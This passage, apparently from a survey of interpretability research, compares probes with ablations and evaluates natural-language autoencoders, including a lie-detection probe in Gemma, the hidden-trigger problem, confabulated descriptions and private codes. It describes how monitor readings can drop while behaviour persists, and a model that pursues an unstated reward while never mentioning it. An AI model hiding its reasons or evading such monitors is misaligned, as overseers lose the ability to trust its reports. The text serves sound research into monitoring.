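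### Properties that the task never needed

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained probes on many language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "a rich catalogue of information that was present in model activations". Many of these researchers took a successful probe as a sign that the model used the property the probe detected. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this assumption by training networks on data in which a property could not help with the task.

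Researchers trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only the 69,652 of 392,702 training examples in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since the tense never varied, it could not help a network tell one answer from another. The researchers then trained a probe to read the tense of new sentences from the networks' activations, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one type of network, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same type trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

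Most of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, which had already been trained on other text. With random initial embeddings, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, so the networks still picked up a little information about tense, whether or not the task required it. In an artificial version of the task, the network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, and the letter c appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe could still identify which strings contained a c well above chance. It did worse on networks with shorter activations, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have room for it.

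### Taking the property away

Ravichander and colleagues knew that tense was useless because they had chosen the training data. With someone else's model, researchers can instead remove the property and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe to find a property, deleted the directions it used from the activation, and repeated both steps until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common answer. They then had BERT predict words from what was left.

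Deleting hundreds of directions would make any model perform worse, so the researchers also deleted equal numbers of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest answer | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
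| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find the start and end of phrases quite well from BERT's representations, yet BERT predicts words slightly more accurately when this information is deleted. Deleting part-of-speech information lowers accuracy by 32 points, while deleting the same number of random directions from the representations lowers it by less than 5. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT also uses grammatical relations, but the evidence for this is much weaker, because deleting that information removed 738 of 768 directions, and deleting that many at random lowers accuracy nearly as much.

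A second control supports the same conclusion. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the true labels back and retrained its last step. If the procedure had removed only the target property, this should have restored the accuracy. It did for part of speech, but for grammatical relations accuracy rose only to 73.8%, so the procedure must have removed other information too.

Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy for a property and the damage from removing it. They tested only six properties, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Their result for one property, phrase boundaries, is clearer but also has limits. They removed the property from the last layer, and they suggest that BERT may already have used it in an earlier one. The procedure also leaves behind any information that only a nonlinear probe could extract. In a further test, they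 hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its original training. Removing information about where phrases end then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

### A truth probe in Gemma

Probes matter more for safety when the property is honesty, since a developer might use one to monitor a model for lies. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) examined such a probe in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. The model was instructed to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False" to factual statements about topics such as cities, inventors and animals. The probe was a single direction in the activations of layer 20. Given one true and one false statement, it correctly identified which was true 98% of the time.

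Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 learned features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction lined up with the probe's, and again by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features that lined up best with the probe were not among those the output was most sensitive to.

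They then subtracted groups of features from the activation and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features from the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large groups that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random groups flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. A developer who suppressed the probe-only features might therefore see the lie detector's reading fall while the model's answers stayed mostly the same.

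The gap narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The paper's title also overstates its results, because removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, which shows that the probe does detect something the model uses. The attempt to identify which features matter from the probe's weights alone failed.

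It is less clear what the important features represent. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Under the instruction to deceive, the model answered 40% of the statements correctly before the removal and 33% after, so the removal didn't make it more honest. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction of the changes as a sign of causal control. That seems right, but removing features that merely favoured the word "True", whatever the statement, would produce the same pattern.

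### Used but hard to decode

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found disagreement in both directions between what can be decoded from an image model's activations and what the model uses. The model was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each one, called a token. It also has a summary token, from which it produces its answer. Huang and Chang trained the model to count between one and ten black shapes, and it made no mistakes.

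Huang and Chang gave a model two images, one containing a square and the other containing the same square and a rectangle. The model answered 1 for the first and 2 for the second. When they copied the square's token from the two-shape image into the one-shape image in the middle layers, the answer changed from 1 to 2, and the opposite swap changed it from 2 to 1. Since the square was the same in both images, its token must have carried some information about the rest of the image.

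A linear probe recovered little of the count from such tokens in the middle layers. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but the swap no longer had any effect. For the summary token, the probe reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swaps changed the answer only in the final layers.

In an account they call preliminary, Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the model is still moving information from the shapes to the summary token. A swap there changes what the summary token receives, whereas later changes to the shapes come too late to affect it. The count in the final shape tokens would then resemble the idle copy, accurate but unable to influence the output.

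The mismatch in the middle layers may be smaller than it looks, because the probe had the harder task. It had to predict the exact count out of ten from one token, while the swap only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. A token that roughly encoded "more than one" could be enough to change the answer even if the probe couldn't recover the exact count from it. In a test with a three-shape image, Huang and Chang removed two squares and replaced the remaining rectangle's token with its token from the full image. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3, which gives some support for this explanation. A probe trained only to distinguish one shape from two would have made a fairer comparison.

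### Used but masked

Ablation can also miss a part that the network uses. The best-known case is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The paper found three attention heads, called name movers, that copy "Mary" to the output. It measured performance by the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, which averaged 3.56. Knocking out all three name movers reduced that gap by only 5%.

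When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name mover heads, which normally do most of the copying, eight other heads took over. These backup heads contribute little to the answer while the name movers work. Someone who relied on this ablation alone would have dismissed the name movers as unimportant. Wang and colleagues avoided this mistake because they had already measured how strongly each head acted on the output in the intact model.

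The backups also cause trouble for anyone who judges a circuit by whether it reproduces the model's output. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads, which achieved 87% of the full model's score gap when everything else was knocked out. A simpler circuit without any backups came even closer to the full model. To expose what it lacked, they removed the same heads K from both the circuit and the model:

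incompleteness = | score gap of the circuit without K − score gap of the model without K |

If K is the three name movers, removing K leaves the full model with backups that the simple circuit lacks, so the difference is large. For the 26-head circuit, the difference was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst K found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap, so the circuit must leave out further parts.

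Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the problem into a method for finding backups. They ablate each head twice, once with the name movers present and once after removing them, and look for growth in the effect:

score of a head = effect of ablating it without the name movers − effect of ablating it with them

With this score, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best measure that used only the intact model. The method also depends on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%, which is worse than chance.

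The 94% somewhat overstates the method's performance, since only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups and a few wrong heads near the top of the list matter a great deal. On average precision, which penalises such errors, the method scored 0.557 out of 1, against 0.098 for the best intact measure. But Gong and colleagues also showed that the heads they had found do the repairing. When they removed the name movers and held those heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that the heads could not compensate, the score gap fell sharply.

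Self-repair occurs in more than one task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it in factual recall, where removing one attention layer increases the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined single attention heads in several models on ordinary text and found the repair imperfect and noisy. Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, a step that rescales an activation to a standard size. When one head's contribution is removed, this step can enlarge the others, even though no component has taken over the missing head's function.

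*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent self-repair comes from one component already counteracting another in the intact model. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the name that the name movers raise. Suppose one head adds 2 to the right answer's score and a second head responds by subtracting 1. Removing the first head removes both contributions, so the score falls by 1 instead of 2. Half of the loss seems to have been repaired, but no backup has become active. A small ablation effect can therefore mean that the component does nothing, that another can replace it, or that another was cancelling part of its effect.

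### An effect without an ordinary role

An intervention can also succeed by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, Y = 2 × h2 + h3

The first unit is not connected to the output, the second is connected but always 0, and the third carries the number. Instead of swapping a whole unit, one can swap along a direction by moving the activation along it until its component in that direction equals that of the activation from another input.

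Suppose x is 1, the other input is 5, and the direction is (1, 1, 0), an equal mixture of h1 and h2. The sum h1 + h2 is 1 for the first input and 5 for the second. Moving along the direction raises both units equally, so each has to rise by 2:

(1, 0, 1) → (3, 2, 1), and Y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The output is exactly what the network gives for an input of 5, as if the swap had replaced the number, but h3, the unit that carries the number, is still 1. The difference between the inputs came from h1, which can't affect the output, and the effect went through h2, which never varies on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

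They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, searching for directions that, when swapped, would make the model behave as if the two names had changed places. They searched the MLP of layer 8, which processes each position in the text separately, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. The MLP expands its input to 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 directions can't influence anything that follows. The table shows how much of the score gap between the names each swap closed. Above 100%, the model favours the wrong name on average.

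| What Makelov and colleagues swapped | Score gap closed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part of each direction that can't affect the output eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect, while the residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. In the first row, swapping the whole MLP activation gives the layer a state it actually has on the other sentence, and this doesn't push the model towards the other name at all.

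In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which several of them had developed. They apply the test to h3 in the copying network, which both sides regard as the right answer. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct unit.

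That result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define swaps for directions of length 1, and stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length makes the output 5, so h3 passes. But (1, 1, 0) then passes too, because removing the disconnected part leaves only one direction in this network. Either way, the test doesn't separate the good direction from the bad one here. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in such a small network, since one could choose new axes that make (1, 1, 0) the working unit. In GPT-2, where far more directions remain, the test separates the two cases.

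Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they would treat as a failure to find anything. A swap can close half of the gap without changing the answer, for example by moving the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several components often contribute to a circuit's answer, and that three that each closed half of the gap would together reliably change it.

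Wu and colleagues ran the search themselves and got nearly the same results, about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They object mainly to the word "illusion", because they see these effects as facts about the network's geometry. Someone who wants to control the model can use such a direction whatever it is called. But Makelov and colleagues have the stronger case about what the model does with real sentences, because swapping the whole activation gives no sign that this MLP carries the order of the names.

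### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

The same distinction matters for people who edit models. Researchers can alter the weights of one layer so that the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". As Makelov and colleagues recount, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that using activation swaps to find the layer that holds a fact doesn't reliably show which layer to edit. Edits can succeed even in weights outside the layers that the swaps identify.

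To explain this, Makelov and colleagues show that swapping an activation along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit, the simplest kind of change to a layer's weights. An edit can therefore create a new route to "Rome" through a dormant pathway without changing the stored fact. This would fit other studies they cite, in which editing a fact often failed to change related ones. For example, an edited model might place the tower in Rome but still recommend it to visitors to France.

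In the experiment behind this explanation, Makelov and colleagues searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only mean "give this answer" and would probably fail on any other fact. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the weight edits, because changing some weights to make the model say "Rome" is no evidence that the fact was stored in those weights.

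### Ruling out plain damage

An ablation that badly damages a model can change its answers, so researchers need a way to tell a specific effect from general harm. The results depend heavily on what replaces the removed value. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's average output. They instead used an average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about who gave the drink to whom but preserves the information that the head is passing on a name.

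Another approach is to test whether removing something from a network spares the abilities that shouldn't depend on it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both images and text. They removed the direction that separates the average text activation from the average image activation while the models answered text-only questions. In one model, Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following directions on a grid fell by 27.6 points, but accuracy at evaluating logical expressions rose by 5.6 points, whereas general damage would have lowered both.

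A random direction can be too weak a control, because removing it may take away much less of the activation than removing the direction under study. Zhang and colleagues therefore also removed directions that took away an equal amount. Removing the original direction hurt performance on the spatial task by 15.2 points more than on the logical task, while removing the matched directions hurt the spatial task by 1.9 points less than the logical task.

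A control task can reveal only the kinds of damage it tests for. In BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, Zhang and colleagues found a direction whose removal reduced performance on the spatial task by 16.8 points more than on the control task. Removing it also cut accuracy on school mathematics problems by 53.6 points, so the direction clearly affects more than spatial reasoning.

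A probe can also read spatial information, with 73% accuracy, from a direction in the route BAGEL uses to interpret images. Removing that direction did not hurt spatial reasoning more than the control task. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions from the route, accuracy fell by 32.3 points on the control tasks and 19.7 points on the spatial ones. They conclude that the spatial information there is entangled with general abilities. None of the linear ablations they tried could therefore show how the model uses the spatial information in particular.

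Tiwari and colleagues found that Gemma still answered "True" or "False" after every ablation. This is a weak test, since a model that answered "False" to everything would pass it. Their comparison of sizes is more convincing. The 16 features that align most closely with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's size and the 16 shared features made up only 5.7%, yet removing the shared features flipped about twice as many answers.

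### Features that track inputs and features that move outputs

Researchers usually name a learned feature after the inputs that activate it. For example, they call a feature a city feature if it responds to statements about cities. Such a label describes an input feature, whose activity tracks some property of what the model reads. An output feature is one that changes what the model does when someone alters it. A feature can be both, but a label based on its inputs doesn't show whether it is also an output feature.

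Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Huang and others examined GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had described. Some neurons whose activity closely followed a concept had little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks that used the concept. Tiwari and colleagues mention a similar result from 2026, in which many features that seemed to represent reasoning turned out to follow particular words.

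Choosing features by their influence on the output is not straightforward either. In Gemma, Tiwari and colleagues compared groups of 16 features:

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity of the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Both of these | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Contribution to the probe's reading, including how strongly each feature fires | 17.6% | 0.40 |
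| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features to which the output was most sensitive did no better than those aligned with the probe. Sensitivity measures the effect of a slight change, so a feature can score highly even if it is almost inactive on the statements being tested and removing it has almost no effect. Tiwari and colleagues found the most effective group by considering both how well each feature aligned with the probe and how active it was. A feature's connections to a probe or to the output are therefore a poor guide to its effect without a measure of its activity on real inputs.

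Each combination of results from a probe and an intervention on the same part leaves something open:

| Probe | Intervention | What the pair supports | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the property | Changes the output | The property is decodable here, and this part can affect the output. | Different directions may be responsible for the two results, or the effect may run through a dormant pathway. |
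| Finds the property | No change | There is no sign that the network uses the property here. | A backup may have taken over, or the network may have used the property in an earlier layer. |
| Finds little | Changes the output | This part matters for the output. | The probe may be too simple or its task too hard, or the intervention may have caused general damage. |
| Finds little | No change | There is no evidence that this part is involved. | The property may be spread over many parts, or absent from the test inputs. |

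Researchers can strengthen the evidence from the first combination by intervening on the same direction that the probe reads, giving it values that it takes on real inputs, and checking that the output changes as the property implies while unrelated abilities remain intact. If the effect also remains after they remove the disconnected part, as it did in GPT-2's residual stream, a dormant pathway becomes an unlikely explanation. Together, these results are good evidence that the network uses the property at that point, on inputs like those tested.

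Researchers can't run either test on something like the dormant trigger until someone has found inputs that contain it, because they need such inputs to train the probe and one to copy from in the swap.

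## Tests of text descriptions scored by reconstruction

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. A researcher who doesn't know what to look for, as with the dormant trigger, would rather have a plain-language description of whatever an activation contains, but then needs a way to tell good descriptions from bad ones. Under one purely informational criterion, a description is good if the activation can be reconstructed from the words alone.

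### Predicting a neuron from its label

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used this idea in 2023 to label single neurons in GPT-2, as Šekrst and Geld recount. A language model writes a label, such as "place names", based on the texts on which a neuron is most active. A model then uses only the label to predict how active the neuron will be on each word of new text. The closer the predictions are to the real activity, the higher the label's score.

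Suppose a neuron responds to capital letters, and the test texts come from travel guides, where most capitalised words are place names. The label "place names" will score well, although it would fail on a list of employees' names. Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their score doesn't distinguish a label for what the neuron responds to from a label for something merely correlated with it. The score also doesn't measure the neuron's influence on the output, which Huang and others found can be close to zero.

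In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that such labels can score highly even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing for a label to describe. Each word enters the network as its own list of numbers, so some units respond more to some words than to others, and a label that lists those words will predict the activity. A high score may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network does with them. Pimentel and colleagues had made a similar argument about probes.

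### Turning an activation into text and back

Natural-language autoencoders apply the same kind of test to a whole activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026, and Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a very similar method. Each training step goes as follows:

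1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record an activation h from a middle-to-late layer.
2. The verbaliser, a full copy of the target model, receives h in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short snippets describing it.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that produced h, reads only the description and returns a guess ĥ.
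4. The reconstructor learns to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely.

The loss is the average squared distance between the activation and the guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the share of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

loss = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ]
variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

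If always guessing the average activation gave an error of 0.5, and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the variance explained would be 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7.

This is an informational definition in the strict sense. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that reducing the reconstruction error raises a lower bound on the information the text carries about the activation. Chen and colleagues' selector and predictor worked the same way, with highlighted words instead of a description.

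An unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as the verbaliser, because it has never been given a layer's activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, using summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads a piece of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the point where the text ends. For a passage of Korean history that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's summary mentioned the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty and the passage's formal chronicle style. The verbaliser learns to write such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This typically gives a variance explained of 0.3 to 0.4, which joint training raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half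 on sixteen H100 chips.

The text is readable English because of the warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from its style. The reconstruction loss doesn't reward readability. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up.

The loss also weights each part of an activation by its size. If the trace of a hidden goal made up 1% of the variation, leaving it out of the description would lower the variance explained by only about 0.01. Mutual information had a similar problem in the dormant trigger example.

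### More information, but no fewer false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks in which they could anticipate what the activation would contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, the score for descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The results therefore show that the descriptions became more informative, but they don't show that the descriptions reveal anything a reader of the text would miss.

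The quality of the writing declined, and the rate of false claims about the text stayed substantial and roughly constant. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to read for recurring themes and to confirm anything important by another method. This is sensible advice, but they could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, because a claim about what the model was planning can't be checked against the text.

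Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and combined the rate of false or unsupported claims with the number of writing defects into one index. The index rose with variance explained, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Any two quantities that both grow during training will correlate, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes false claims. Still, the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the checkable claims from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models.

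One of their examples suggests why training allows this. The text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly says that someone's real name has just appeared, but it offers three different names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These two surnames are wrong but end like the right one. If that similarity helps the reconstructor get closer to the activation, training rewards the verbaliser for a false statement.

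*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) took this further by using deliberately implausible summaries for the warm start of an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba. After the full training, the autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, while 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A judge model rated only 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's statements plausible, down from 21% after the warm start. A judge's rating of plausibility isn't a measure of truth, but if two sets of descriptions can differ this much in content and give almost equally good reconstructions, a good reconstruction score is very little reason to believe a description.

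### Editing the text and steering the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't rely on reconstruction alone. They also used the descriptions to intervene, which is a test of a different kind. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model tended to complete with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gives a direction Δ, which they added to the original activation with an adjustable strength α:

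Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)
h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers estimated that the steering succeeded about half the time. Some of the results were odd, such as a line that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise that the added direction may simply make the model more likely to write about mice, because the edited text contains the word "mouse". Their second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions also contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. It nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions did mention it, and the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout. Steering with the difference at a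 single position raised the share of odd answers more than steering with a random direction did. Since the edit didn't name any answer, it can't have worked by promoting one directly. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may be responding as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the experiment shows that some state is connected to the choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards some output.

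The weaker reading seems right, though the word "belief" is the less important issue. Someone who wants to predict or control the model may not care whether a state is a belief or a record of the instructions, as long as changing it has the expected effect. The bigger problem is that adding "penalty" might work even if the original activation contained nothing about a reward, much as a swap can work through a dormant pathway. The steering experiment tests whether the reconstructor can produce a direction that changes the model's behaviour as intended, not whether the verbaliser described the original activation correctly. A random direction is also a weak control because it doesn't encode a message. A better control would be to edit a claim known to be false and steer with the result. If that worked equally well, the success of edits to true claims would not be evidence for the description.

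Replacing the whole activation is closer to an interchange intervention, because little of the original remains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this in the rhyme experiment by replacing the real activation with one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently produced "mouse", with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning of the rhyme. The choice of layer may therefore explain the failure on Opus 4.6, but if so, the method depends on someone finding the right layer by other means.

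Šekrst and Geld propose making the edit-and-steer procedure a routine check. An auditor would edit any claim about what a state does. If the reconstruction didn't change, the auditor would mark the claim as unverified. If it did, the auditor would steer the model with the difference and check whether it behaved as the claim implied. This would be better than only reading the text, but their own objection still applies, because the edit again supplies the content that the model reacts to. Deleting a claim and checking whether the behaviour disappears would come closer to testing what the state originally contained.

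### Identifying an activation without describing it

This dispute reflects a more general argument about what reconstruction scores measure. Šekrst and Geld divide a description into a part that identifies the state and a part that characterises it. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If the second part instead said that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation, whether or not they were true. An intervention could distinguish the two versions, because they imply different effects of altering the state.

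Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that true claims help reconstruction. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect this order if reconstruction depended on how close claims are to the subject, since true claims are usually the closest. The trends were also noisy, and all of the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test the characterising half of a description.

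In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested the distinction directly, using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 conversations. For each activation, he ran the verbaliser's description and up to eight alternatives through the reconstructor and compared how close each result was to the real activation. When the alternatives described activations from other conversations, the original description came closer in all 320 comparisons. When they were copies of the original with one claim made false, it came closer only 60.2% of the time across 35 conversations. The 95% interval, from 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

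In one case, the description correctly gave the topic of a user's question as trademark compliance, and the rival description only changed "trademark" to "copyright". Such changes hardly affect the reconstruction. The next table gives the average increase in reconstruction error, measured as the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one.

| What replaces the description | Increase in error |
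|---|---|
| The same text with one claim made false | 0.06° |
| A light paraphrase with every claim intact | 1.78° |
| The description of another activation | 23.86° |

A true description in different words thus disturbs the reconstructor far more than a false one in nearly the same words.

The 60.2% is less reliable than it looks, both because the sample is small and because Denamganaï assumes, with no independent way of knowing, that the verbaliser's own description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the checkable claims from the released autoencoder for this same model were false or unsupported. If many of the original claims were false, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, and even a reconstructor that favoured true claims would be expected to score near 50%. The angles don't depend on this assumption, because changing the claim moves the error by only a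 few hundredths of a degree whichever version is true. Even if that difference always favoured the true version, it would reward the verbaliser very little for getting the claim right.

Denamganaï's test was also generous because it compared each description with the real activation, which a person reading the text never sees. Some of the missing signal may be recoverable, however. In a related test, the corrupted descriptions had altered words but not necessarily false claims. A small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output scored 0.903 at telling originals from corrupted versions, where 0.5 is chance. The plain distance scored 0.533. Denamganaï hasn't yet tried the classifier on the false claims.

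Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited single claims in a similar way and found a starker result. He changed each of 1,517 specific claims from a Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, and the reconstruction score fell noticeably for about 2% of them. This figure is a lower bound, because the method also missed most mentions of a topic that he knew the activation contained. Reconstruction quality held up under paraphrasing but dropped sharply when he masked the content words. He attributes much of the problem to the activations, which hold the gist of a text far more clearly than its details. The verbaliser still has to write something specific, so it seems to invent details.

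A high reconstruction score therefore looks much like the high label scores on random networks. Denamganaï describes work by Audrey Anurin, who fed descriptions from one model's verbaliser into another model's reconstructor. Reconstruction worsened by an amount equal to only 20% to 60% of the gain from joint training. She concluded that much of the reconstruction comes from common-sense summaries of the preceding text. A summary of the prompt will usually identify the right activation among many, but it may contain nothing about the network that produced the activation.

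### Private codes

Descriptions can also score well without being true if the verbaliser and reconstructor train together and develop a private code, much as Jethani and colleagues' selector and predictor did. Dingeto found such codes in small models that he trained on made-up stories and market listings. He generated every text from a template, so he knew which claims were true.

In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. For example, the verbaliser might write "mirror" whenever the story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn to decode that word as "lamp". When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, which had not learned the code, the share of coded claims on which the reconstruction depended fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their influence.

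Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their full-sized autoencoders for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The variance explained dropped only slightly. Denamganaï found that a typical rewrite by an outside model moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description, although about one rewrite in twenty seriously damaged it. These results make it unlikely that the autoencoders rely on secret spellings or peculiar phrasing. They don't rule out a code like the one with the mirror, because a French translation would still mention a mirror. Detecting such a code requires knowing the truth or using an independent reconstructor, as Dingeto did.

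### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's proposed repair, from July 2026, changes the target model and leaves the reader alone. His method, RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to one of the model's layers during training. Each has to read some chosen piece of content from the activations, such as whether a certain word has appeared recently, and the model pays for their mistakes as well as its own:

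total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifiers' loss

Here w is the weight given to the classifiers. In the artificial texts, this worked almost perfectly. Fresh probes could recover all of the chosen content, new verbalisers gave true descriptions of it, and the codes disappeared. The model's own performance barely dropped.

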